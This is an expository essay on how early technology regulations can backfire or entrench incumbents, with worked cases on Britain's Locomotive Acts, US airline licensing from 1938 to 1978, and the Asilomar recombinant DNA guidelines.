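# When early technology rules backfire or protect established firms: eight historical cases

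## What it means for a rule to backfire, and how to tell

Governments regulate new technologies for reasons such as preventing accidents or protecting buyers who cannot judge a product for themselves. Usually they act on poor information, because nobody yet knows what the technology will do. Some of the resulting rules work, but others shelter established firms from competition or worsen the problem they were meant to fix. The following sections draw on eight cases, which run from US airline licensing in 1938 to European data protection law in 2018 and include rules on recombinant DNA, embryo research, genetically modified crops, nanotechnology, encryption exports and the early internet.

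A rule backfires when it leaves the problem it targeted worse than it would have been without the rule, or when it causes a larger harm elsewhere. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule (the counterfactual), so someone has to estimate it. An expensive rule that achieves little has not backfired, and neither has a rule that did less good than a better one would have. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle describes American cars fitted with catalytic converters to cut emissions. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so thrifty drivers used leaded petrol and ruined the converters. Yandle argues that emissions were higher than they would have been with slightly modified engines or some other plan. He is comparing one rule with another, and does not establish whether the air ended up dirtier than it would have been with no rule.

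An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a rule takes effect. Entrenchment happens when a rule makes it harder for new firms to challenge incumbents. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Entrenchment can happen without capture, because even an honest regulator can entrench incumbents by demanding expensive paperwork.

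### Four ways a rule can do harm

People may continue a restricted activity out of sight or abroad, where the rule does not reach. Sunday closing laws, the source of Yandle's title, shut bars and liquor stores for a day and left the trade to bootleggers. But if one drinker in ten goes to a bootlegger, the laws still reduce drinking. A rule backfires only if a large share of the activity moves, or if the activity that moves becomes much more dangerous.

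A rule can also shut out small firms by imposing a fixed compliance cost, which does not shrink with the size of the firm or product. If a safety dossier costs $1 million, a company with sales of $200 million spends 0.5% of its sales on it, while a company with sales of $2 million spends 50%. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large drug companies bear the cost of US drug approval far better than small innovators do, and that the Dodd-Frank bank rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman allows that such rules may do good on balance. Entrenching large firms in this way is a harm to weigh against a rule's benefits, and does not by itself prove that the rule backfired.

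Some rules make entry depend on permission, which incumbents control or which officials ration for their benefit. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler asked why an industry with political power would want rules when it could ask for cash. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but every new refinery could have claimed a share of it. He therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. He pointed to the federal insurer of bank deposits, whose power to refuse insurance had cut the rate of new bank formation by 60 percent, and to interstate trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they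 hauled grew immensely.

Finally, a technical limit may outlive its purpose. Lawmakers set a speed, weight or material to suit the machines of the time, and the limit stays in law after the machines change. An outdated rule can also hurt the firms it protects. Yandle's example is the telephone monopoly AT&T, whose inventions helped open up new businesses that its regulated status barred it from entering.

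### Why such rules get made, and why they last

The sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) gives five reasons why deliberate action produces results that nobody intended. People may not know enough to foresee the results. They may make an error, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they do not look past it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may hold values that forbid them to weigh consequences at all. And a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen results are always bad. More research would remove only some of the causes he lists. This matters for early regulation because a legislature in a hurry after an accident may have the facts and ignore them.

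In Merton's account, lawmakers mostly mean well. Stigler's central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it run for its own benefit. The industry can do this because it has more at stake than each member of the public. An oil import quota costs each household too little to make studying it worthwhile, but it is worth a lot of money to refiners, who can offer politicians money and votes. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote.

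That claim is too strong, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Businesses often fight costly rules and lose. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, which is hard to explain with a theory based on incumbents' demand for protection. Stigler's own evidence also shows that incumbents gain unequally. In 1959 the smallest refiners received import quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily oil input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market.

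Yandle's version is more useful for judging particular rules. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. He explained this with the example of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists support Sunday closing laws on principle and provide the public argument, while bootleggers support them for profit and provide the organisation. Regulators are content because a simple uniform law is easy to administer. Once both groups want a rule, repealing it is hard. The rule may still be a good one, because the moral argument for it may be right.

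In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that would remain even if nobody lobbied, which he called the dilemma of control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the book's best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, other technologies and habits have developed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, according to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 anyone could have changed its design cheaply, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or lead in petrol.

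Most of Collingridge's arguments concern remedies for the dilemma, though people often quote it as a reason for despair. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that the literature cites him far more than it engages with his arguments. He wanted decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are inexpensive to reverse, and he wanted several technical options kept open at once. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought impossible. The objection seems right, though it is weaker than Croy suggests, because people usually know something about the likely consequences. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes a similar point from the historical record. Authorities have managed risks better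 where they understood how the harm would come about, even when the technology was new, and worse where the harm depended on how people would respond to it.

The same reasoning applies to rules. Firms that paid to comply with a rule and officials who enforce it, among others, come to depend on it, and it is easiest to change when least is known about its effects.

### Testing a claim of backfire

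The simplest test compares the years before a rule with the years after it, but other things change over the same period. If prices were already falling by a tenth a year, another fall of a tenth is not evidence that the rule changed prices. Firms also see rules coming and act early, so part of the effect occurs before the rule begins. Legislatures also tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and it might then have eased without the rule.

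Comparing a place that had the rule with one that didn't rules out causes that affected both equally. But places differ, often for the same reasons that only one of them adopted the rule. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler suspected that the railways, which feared trucks most on short hauls, had influenced the limits. As he predicted, across 48 states each additional 100 miles in the average rail haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, point out that thinly populated states have long rail hauls because people live far apart, and that heavy trucks on empty roads endanger fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety could therefore have produced the same pattern. Stigler had better evidence in the wording of two state laws, which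 population density does not explain. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Displacement distorts the comparison in a different way. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have a hundred laboratories, and a rule in one drives ten of its laboratories into the other. The gap between the countries is now twenty, double the ten that the first country lost.

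Economists therefore often combine the two methods and compare changes, not levels. If yearly start-ups fall from 100 to 70 in a country with the rule and from 100 to 90 in one without it, the rule's estimated effect is a loss of 20 start-ups a year, not 30. This estimate assumes that start-ups in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Economists usually check whether they did so in the years before it.

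Such methods cannot show how often rules backfire if the cases come from a skewed sample, as these eight do. They were chosen because they are famous and well documented, and rules that work without incident rarely become either. The cases can still show how harm comes about.

### A worked example: the red flag laws

Parliament passed Locomotive Acts in 1861, 1865 and 1878 to govern self-propelled vehicles on British roads. The 1865 Act, which required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle with a red flag, is now a common warning against early regulation. Marsden (2015), in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, quotes a writer who says the Act "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport" in Britain for more than 25 years. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, repeats the charge that a three-decade delay lost Britain its early lead in cars, but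 says in a footnote that proving it is beyond the article's scope.

| Year | The law | The vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | Limits of 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns; crew of two | Steam traction engines, mostly for farm work |
| 1865 | Limits of 4 mph and 2 mph; crew of three, one walking 60 yards ahead with a red flag | Traction engines |
| 1878 | Flag dropped; someone still walks 20 yards ahead; speed limits stay | Traction engines |
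| 1885–86 | No change | Carl Benz builds and unveils a petrol car in Germany |
| 1888 | No change | Edward Butler builds a petrol tricycle in England |
| Early 1890s | No change | A few French and German cars reach Britain |
| 1896 | Vehicles under three tons escape the Acts; limit of 14 mph or less | British car production begins |

Parliament abolished the flag requirement in 1878, seven years before Benz had a working car, so it can be left out of this case, though some counties kept it through local by-laws. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* corrects the legend that the 1896 London to Brighton run celebrated the end of the flag. Lindsey makes the same mistake, dating the repeal to 1896, eighteen years late.

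The early lead is also doubtful. Britain had steam carriages on its roads in the 1830s, but they had almost disappeared by 1860, before the first of the Acts. In 1865 Parliament had in mind engines weighing up to 14 tons. One member described machines nine feet wide on twelve-foot roads, and others spoke of fatal accidents. It is disputed whether railway and carriage interests got the limits tightened. Lindsey's source for the lobbying is Marsden's newspaper column. The 1861 Act came out of negotiations in which engine makers and progressive farmers wanted a legal right to use the roads.

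The speed limit and the requirement for a walking attendant applied to every car in Britain until November 1896. The 1865 Act covered anything "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so rules written for traction engines also applied to light petrol tricycles. These limits had clearly outlived their purpose, and Butler gave direct testimony of the harm. He wrote in 1890 that the authorities would not allow his machine on the roads and that he had given up developing it.

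British car production began in the year the limits ended, but that timing doesn't prove the limits had held it back. Harry Lawson bought the British rights to the Daimler engine in 1895, and the would-be carmakers then campaigned for the new Act. Cars had become worth making, and that helped to change the law. Comparing Britain with other countries doesn't settle the question either. Germany had Benz and Daimler, and the United States overtook every other country even though some American states passed red flag laws of their own.

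The British car industry was the largest in Europe by the 1930s, so the Acts did not kill it. They may have delayed it by at most eleven years, counting from Benz's first car, and probably by less, since hardly anyone was selling cars before 1890. The length of any delay is unknown. Butler broke up his tricycle for scrap in 1896, the year Parliament lifted the limits, because so few people had shown interest in it.

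## US airline licensing, 1938 to 1978

From 1938 to 1978, American law limited who could sell a flight, between which cities and at what price. Economists can measure the law's effects unusually well because a few airlines flew the same planes but were not subject to it. Writers on AI policy still draw on the case, as in *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024).

### Why the airlines asked for a regulator

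American airlines lost a lot of money in the 1930s. Edgar Gorrell, president of their trade body, the Air Transport Association, told Congress in 1937 that half of the $125 million invested in them had gone. The figure comes from Bluestone (1953), in *The Problem of Competition Among Domestic Trunk Airlines*, who had worked as an economist for the regulator. Gorrell blamed cutthroat competition. Bluestone points out that the public had demanded regulation of the railways, whereas the airlines asked for it themselves. A lawyer for the association drafted the legislation, according to Levine (1976), in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*

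Congress regulated the airlines because many people thought a new industry needed protection and subsidy to develop at all when railways still carried most passengers and freight (FindLaw, 1998). The bill's sponsor in the House, Clarence Lea, argued that "unbridled and unregulated competition is a public menace".

Congress passed the *Civil Aeronautics Act* in June 1938. The agency it created became the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940. The Board decided which airlines could operate, which cities each could serve and what fares they could charge. An airline had to publish its fares, charge exactly those fares, and give thirty days' notice of any change. It also needed permission to abandon a route. Congress told the agency to encourage competition only "to the extent necessary to assure the sound development" of the air transport system.

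Congress did not allow certificates to restrict an airline's right to change its schedules, aircraft or onboard comforts. The Board could therefore set fares but had little direct power over how many seats airlines flew or how many of them were empty.

### How an airline got a certificate

Airlines already flying in 1938 could skip a test that newcomers had to pass, an arrangement lawyers call grandfathering. An airline that applied within 120 days and showed that it had operated continuously since 14 May received a certificate for the routes it served, unless its service had been "inadequate and inefficient". The certificates had no end date. Sixteen airlines, known as the trunk carriers, came to hold the main long-distance routes this way.

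A newcomer applied in writing, and the Board posted a notice. Any interested person, including an airline already on the route, could file a protest. After a public hearing, the Board had to refuse the application unless it found that the applicant was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and that the service was "required by the public convenience and necessity".

A competent newcomer could prove its fitness, but necessity depended on the market. An airline already flying the route could point to its own flights as evidence that the public had all the service it required. A rival offering the same flight at half the price would then have to show why a cheaper seat was necessary. The Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, compares the hearings to a kabuki dance, elaborately choreographed and often predictable in outcome.

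Some applicants never got a hearing. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, asked to fly from coast to coast for $79. The Board did not hear the case, saying the flights would duplicate existing service. Under its rules, applications lapsed if they were not heard within three years. Levine, who worked at the Board as an attorney around that time, calculated with an airline economist that World would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment with a quarter to a third of its seats empty. World applied again in the 1970s with a fare of $89, when the regular fare was $174.

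The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, published in January 1978, reports that 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950 and the Board had granted none. The market, measured in miles flown by paying passengers, had grown to more than 240 times its 1938 size. According to FindLaw, mergers had cut the sixteen trunk carriers to ten by 1978, and those ten held 90 percent of the market.

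The Board did let in smaller firms, provided they did not compete with the trunk carriers. It licensed local airlines and charter operators, and it exempted companies whose planes carried no more than 30 people. It also let trunk carriers onto each other's routes. Bluestone reports that the share of passenger traffic on routes with more than one airline rose from 41 percent in 1940 to 63.5 percent in 1950. Airlines still competed, but the Board admitted no new ones to the main routes and kept the existing ones from competing on price.

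### The comparison with California and Texas

The Board's power over fares and entry was based on interstate trade, so an airline that flew only within California or only within Texas could largely avoid it. Both states have large cities far enough apart for airlines to fill jets flying between them. Levine made the California comparison in a 1965 law journal article and was still using it ten years later, with newer fares.

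In *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977), a debate on reforming the Board, Senator Edward Kennedy compared fares on two routes of similar length. The in-state fare from San Diego to San Francisco, 456 miles, was $32, or 7 cents a mile. The Board's fare from Boston to Washington, 399 miles, was $56, or 14 cents a mile.

Weather or crowded airports might explain some of the fare gap between the Boston and San Diego routes. A better comparison is a single route that had both intrastate and interstate fares, where a traveller who bought the ticket outside the state could pay the Board's price for the same flight.

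| Route | In-state fare | Board fare | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to San Francisco, 1976 | $22.50 | $44 | Levine |
| Dallas to San Antonio, 1977 | $15 to $25 | $41 | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Miami to Orlando, 1977 | $18 | $36 | Kennedy and colleagues |

In a 1970 book, the economist William Jordan compared fares on routes within California with fares on routes in the north-east. He concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to the magazine Reason (1973).

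Jordan had few routes to work with, so in 1972 Theodore Keeler of Berkeley built a cost model. He recalculated the trunk carriers' actual costs as if their planes had only coach seats, flew about 60 percent full and stayed within the distances that suited them, then added a normal return on capital. On 30 busy routes, the published 1969 fares were 20 to 95 percent above his estimates.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reproduced Keeler's results in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), replaced part of his model with the Board's own, and extended it to the national market. They found that fares were 52 percent too high in 1969 and 22 percent too high in 1974, and that the excess cost passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year over that period.

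The estimate depends heavily on how many seats an airline would put in a plane. When GAO kept the trunk carriers' actual seating, the excess fell to between 6 and 39 percent. Part of the "overcharge" therefore paid for legroom, and GAO said that cheaper flights would be more crowded and, on some routes, less frequent. Whether the higher fares harmed passengers depends on what they wanted. Passengers flying within California or Texas could choose, and they filled the crowded planes, but travellers between states could not buy the cheaper seat.

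The airlines also gave other reasons for the in-state carriers' lower fares. Albert Casey, president of American Airlines, said that the in-state carriers served no food, but he put the cost of a meal at about $4, some 2 percent of a ticket. Others pointed to cheap labour, but Kennedy answered that the in-state airlines' pilots and mechanics belonged to the same national unions and earned the same wages. As Judge Wilkey noted in *California v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1978), California was not a free market, since a state commission set the fares there. This is a better objection, but the gap was about as wide in Texas, where competition set fares.

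The industry's main defence in the 1970s was that high fares on busy routes paid for flights to small towns. Edwin Colodny, president of Allegheny Airlines, insisted that the whole system depended on these transfers. Kennedy said that his investigators had examined several airlines' books and found no significant transfers, and that a third of the communities on the regulated network had lost its service in fifteen years anyway. Small commuter airlines, outside the Board's control and without subsidy, had taken over service to about two thirds of those communities. Colodny's best point was that half of the 157 places that local service had dropped since 1962 produced fewer than five passengers a day.

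### Where the money went

Despite high fares and growing demand, the airlines did not become rich. John Robson, who chaired the Board from 1975 to 1977, cited an article in American Airlines' in-flight magazine reporting that the industry had earned the return the Board allowed only once in twenty-five years.

Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, traces this to the freedom over schedules that Congress had written into the Act. Airlines that could not cut prices competed for passengers with more flights, newer planes and better meals. Each extra flight cost money and left more seats empty. Between 1954 and 1965 California's in-state airlines filled 71 percent of their seats, while the trunk carriers filled 59 percent in coach. According to Kennedy's figures for the Boeing 727, Pacific Southwest Airlines, the largest Californian carrier, fitted 158 seats and filled 60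 percent of them, or about 95 passengers per flight. American fitted 121 and filled 55 percent, or about 67 passengers.

Bluestone had noticed the empty seats in 1953 and wanted less competition. He estimated that it wasted at least $84 million that year by splitting passengers among too many flights. He was probably right about the waste on the routes he studied, but it came from competition at fixed fares. The Californian airlines competed on price as well as service and flew fuller planes.

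Jordan argues that some of the gains went to unions and aircraft makers. Unions could win higher pay because no cheaper airline could enter and undercut their employers, and aircraft makers sold more planes than they otherwise would have. The Board fits Stigler's idea that industries seek control over entry, but the established airlines competed away much of the gain and so kept their market position better than their profits.

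Congress wanted a stable national network and "economical and efficient service" at reasonable charges. The network grew enormously, though Levine remarks that it is easy to look good early in a technology's development, and that pocket calculators had improved faster with no regulator. The in-state airlines provide strong evidence that the Act backfired on fares, leaving travellers worse off than they would have been without the Board.

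### Repeal, and what followed

Kennedy chaired the Senate subcommittee on administrative procedure that examined the Board in 1974 and 1975. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, was its counsel. The subcommittee heard 72 witnesses over ten days (Kennedy, 1976, *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*). President Ford's staff had a bill ready by October 1975. Its aims included easier entry and a range within which airlines could set their own fares, according to a White House memo (1975). Consumer groups and conservatives both backed reform, while most of the large regulated airlines and the industry's unions opposed it.

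Levine thought in early 1976 that deregulation was unlikely, because the airlines had too much at stake and travellers too little, but it became law within three years. The Board had decided that its system no longer served the public, and it began to loosen the rules. Its last reforming chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, stresses in *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* that the change began before the statute. President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978, after votes of 83 to 9 in the Senate and 363 to 8 in the House. Under the new law, applicants had only to show that a service was consistent with the public convenience and necessity, and opponents had to prove otherwise. The Board lost its power over routes in 1981 and over fares in 1983, and it closed at the start of 1985.

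*The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (1986), by Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston, gives the best-known estimate of the effect. It estimates that if the deregulated system had already existed in 1977, travellers would have gained about $6 billion a year and airlines $2.5 billion, in 1977 dollars. Morrison and Winston's later work put fares in the early 1990s about a fifth below what the Board's rules would have produced. Such estimates grow less certain with every year since the Board closed. The direction of the estimated effects matches what Keeler and GAO had predicted from the in-state airlines.

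Critics reply that mergers undid the gains. Colodny had warned in 1977 that profits would go to a few very large airlines, and Dempsey (2008), a legal scholar, describes the industry under deregulation as very highly concentrated. The three largest American airlines in 2026 (American, Delta and United) all got their first certificates through grandfathering. Levine had wrongly expected many more airlines, and smaller ones, because he believed the Board's rules had made the big carriers inefficiently large.

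California is the critics' best example. In the late 1980s USAir bought Pacific Southwest and American bought its rival AirCal, so two of the airlines that had served as evidence for deregulation disappeared. In January 1989 American, United and USAir raised the unrestricted one-way fare between Los Angeles and the San Francisco area to $148, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *L.A.-Bay Area Air Fare Goes to $148*. Adjusted for inflation, that was about three times the in-state fare of 1976, and more than the Board's own fare had been.

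But most passengers by then flew on discount tickets. The Los Angeles Times (1990) also cites a state study that found fares within California up 40 percent in ten years. Consumer prices rose by about 60 percent in the 1980s, so the typical fare had fallen in real terms. Besides deregulation, the mergers also resulted from decisions by the Department of Transportation, which inherited the Board's power to approve them and allowed two large ones in 1986 against the Justice Department's advice. The concentration is a real drawback, but a stricter merger policy could have prevented some of it without bringing back the Board, under which ten airlines had held 90 percent of the market.

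### Safety rules for the same planes

Congress put safety in a separate part of the 1938 Act. Federal inspectors certify each aircraft design, each aircraft, each pilot and each airline's operations, and since 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration has done this work. The deregulators kept these safety powers, which had always applied to Pacific Southwest and Southwest as fully as to American.

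Safety certification, like the Board's fitness test, requires applicants to meet a standard that any number of them can meet. Rivals have no say over whether the public needs another airline. Complying with the rules still costs money, which burdens small firms more.

Defenders of the Board predicted that price competition would make airlines skimp on maintenance. Levine recalls an industry representative hinting that hospitals would go without serum. GAO found little support for such fears in 1977. Studies had shown no correlation between airlines' profits and their fatality rates, and both the Air Transport Association and the Department of Transportation agreed that safety was not a reason for or against economic regulation.

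The later record supports this. In most years of the 1970s, at least one crash of an American airliner killed dozens of people. The worst involving an in-state airline came a month before Carter signed the Act, when a Pacific Southwest jet hit a light aircraft over San Diego, killing 144 people. Investigators attributed the crash to the crew losing sight of the other plane, not to cost-cutting. Between February 2009 and January 2025, when traffic was several times larger than in the 1970s, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person on board.

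Accidents were already becoming rarer before 1978, partly because of better engines and radar, so the trend can't be credited to deregulation. The figures show only that the predicted decline in safety did not happen. They are weaker evidence of how much the safety rules achieved. Every airline had to follow those rules, so their effect can't be measured by comparing airlines, as the effect of fare regulation could be in California.

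### What critics said before 1970

Two federal departments identified the main fault of the certificate system before it became law. In December 1936 the Commerce Department told the Senate that it was "unalterably opposed" to the certificate requirement while the industry was so young and had too little competition to develop its traffic. The Post Office, which paid the airlines to carry mail, wrote in March 1937 that monopolies would probably result if independent operators could not fly without a certificate. Bluestone quotes both.

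*Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (Levine, 1976) traces proposals for major change back to 1951, when the economist Lucile Keyes published a book-length critique of the Board's control of entry. Richard Caves of Harvard concluded in 1962 that the industry could perform reasonably well without economic regulation. These critics were in the minority for a long time. In the late 1940s, the heads of the five largest airlines, a presidential commission and a committee of investment bankers all said there was too much competition.

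Californian airlines had been undercutting the trunk carriers since 1949, and in August 1965 the Board's own staff published a study of traffic and fares between Los Angeles and San Francisco. GAO later used that study and similar ones to estimate that a 10 percent cut in fares increases travel by about 13 percent, so lower fares would have raised the airlines' revenue.

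## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar meeting and the rules that followed, 1973 to the 1980s

In the 1970s molecular biologists asked for limits on their own experiments because they feared creating new diseases, although the experiments had harmed nobody. The airlines of the 1930s, by contrast, had asked for a regulator to protect them from competitors. The biologists paused some of the work in 1974 and met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Later calls for an "Asilomar for AI" refer to this episode.

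### Joining genes from different species

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. Biologists in the 1970s usually started with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces with such ends will pair up, and a second enzyme seals the join. A biologist can therefore cut open a plasmid, add a frog gene, close the ring and put it into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium copies the frog gene each time it divides, so one cell soon becomes a colony of millions that all carry it. Biologists call this cloning the gene. If the cell can also read the gene, it makes the gene's protein, so bacteria with a gene for human insulin could manufacture insulin.

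### Mertz's experiment and the 1974 letter

Janet Mertz joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford as a graduate student in 1970. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, into *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course in June 1971. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, the instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes could spread through the population, and he urged Berg to stop.

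Berg at first saw no real danger, but he suspended the work that winter after consulting colleagues (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz had already given it up, partly because she had wider doubts about genetic engineering. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis discovered that EcoRI made it easy to join any two pieces of DNA, and she used the method to combine SV40 with a plasmid. When someone at a conference that August asked whether she had put the combined DNA into bacteria, she said she had destroyed it in a steriliser.

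Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) then used the method to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Boyer described the result at a conference in June 1973. It worried the participants, who had the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, write to the National Academy of Sciences. By October, Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had cloned frog DNA in *E. coli*.

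The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. In July 1974 his committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids. The letter also asked them to think carefully before cloning any animal DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it.

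### The meeting and the guidelines

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, nearly a third of them from outside the United States. Lawyers and journalists also attended. Before the meeting, three working groups had rated types of experiment by danger, but the participants disagreed about whether they needed rules. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed restrictions.

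Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised away his worries if his own work had been at stake. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened many of the scientists by explaining what they and their universities might owe if their work made someone ill. The next day they approved the organisers' recommendations by a large majority, with Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voting against.

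The recommendations ended the moratorium, matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and put off a few experiments. An NIH committee worked out the details, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines used two kinds of containment. One was physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory and had four levels, from P1 to P4.

| Level | Laboratory | Typical source of the cloned DNA under the 1976 rules |
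|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary bench and standard good practice | Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* |
| P2 | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates spray | Plants and many cold-blooded animals |
| P3 | Sealed off from public corridors; air flows inwards | Birds and mammals other than primates |
| P4 | Isolated unit with airlocks and sealed cabinets or full-body suits | Humans, other primates and animal viruses |

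Biological containment means using organisms that should die if they escape. The lowest grade was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that biologists had grown in laboratories for decades. For the next grade, researchers had to show that no more than one in 100 million of the bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. They usually met this standard by disabling genes so that the strain needed nutrients found only in its culture dish. The highest grade required further tests in animals or people. Researchers who used a safer strain could work in a less secure laboratory. For example, cloning human DNA required a P4 laboratory with a strain of the second grade, but only a P3 laboratory with a strain of the third.

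Many biologists believed that animal chromosomes contained dormant tumour viruses. They expected viruses from our closest relatives to be the most likely to infect us, so the guidelines required stricter precautions for DNA from species more similar to humans. This was an informed guess about a hazard that nobody had observed. The guidelines also banned some work outright, including any outdoor release of engineered organisms, a restriction that later affected engineered crops.

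The penalty for violating the original guidelines was the loss of NIH money. They therefore bound only research that NIH supported, and private companies were free to ignore them (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

### How the rules were relaxed

NIH expected to revise the levels as evidence came in, and it soon did. By 1977 most specialists agreed that the K-12 strain was safe for cloning. That year biologists discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt most animal genes and that bacteria cannot edit out. A bacterium that took up a natural animal gene was therefore unlikely to make that gene's protein.

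Foreign competition also mattered. When the 1974 letter appeared, some European scientists suspected the Americans of publishing exciting results and then stopping others from following them up. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, then pressed for looser rules (Cassata and de Chadarevian 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). In France, two scientists cloned fragments of a virus in a P3 laboratory when the American rules required P4. A European visitor told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that such work was under way abroad, and the New York Times reported it. The next month, virologists from both continents met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself. NIH adopted most of their recommendations in December 1978 and shifted the burden of proof towards people who wanted special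 precautions.

EMBO also ran an experiment in which scientists joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to plasmids and measured how well the combinations infected mouse cells. None was as infectious as the DNA of the virus alone, and most were much less so. But EMBO's committee received the results in February 1980, more than a year after NIH had relaxed the rules. The committee had also made up its mind by February 1976, before the guidelines were final, when it described them as "the upper limit of stringency necessary" and hoped its experiments would help loosen them.

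So the people judging the danger also wanted to do the experiments. Their judgement turned out to be sound, but scientists in the same position could have persuaded themselves that a real hazard was minor. The procedure did at least make the rules easy to correct. Singer wrote in 1976 that she and her colleagues were trying to head off legislation because it would be inflexible, and Congress never passed any. NIH loosened its rules within two and a half years, whereas Congress took forty years to repeal the airline rules of 1938.

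The guidelines are still in force. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) states that compliance is mandatory at every institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA work, and that a few experiments need NIH's approval in advance.

### Did the precautions prevent harm?

Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. They did most of these experiments after NIH had relaxed the rules, so containment cannot explain the good record. Biologists have also learned that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the new combinations are less novel than they seemed in 1974.

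The precautions might not have been enough against a real hazard either. If an engineered germ escapes from a laboratory once a month, Grace reasons, procedures that halve the rate would halve the problem for a germ that causes a stomach ache, but would delay a catastrophic pandemic by only a month. The disabled strains were also hardier than their makers thought. The geneticist George Church and colleagues later found that such strains could live on nutrients from burst cells of wild *E. coli*, which tend to end up in the same places.

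Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known better in 1975. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued at the time that engineered bacteria would be less fit than wild ones and would die out. Watson came to see the whole exercise as a mistake. Berg agreed that his group had overestimated the risks, "but we had no data as a basis for deciding". He recalled that most of his committee thought there was little or no risk, but that nobody could say it was zero.

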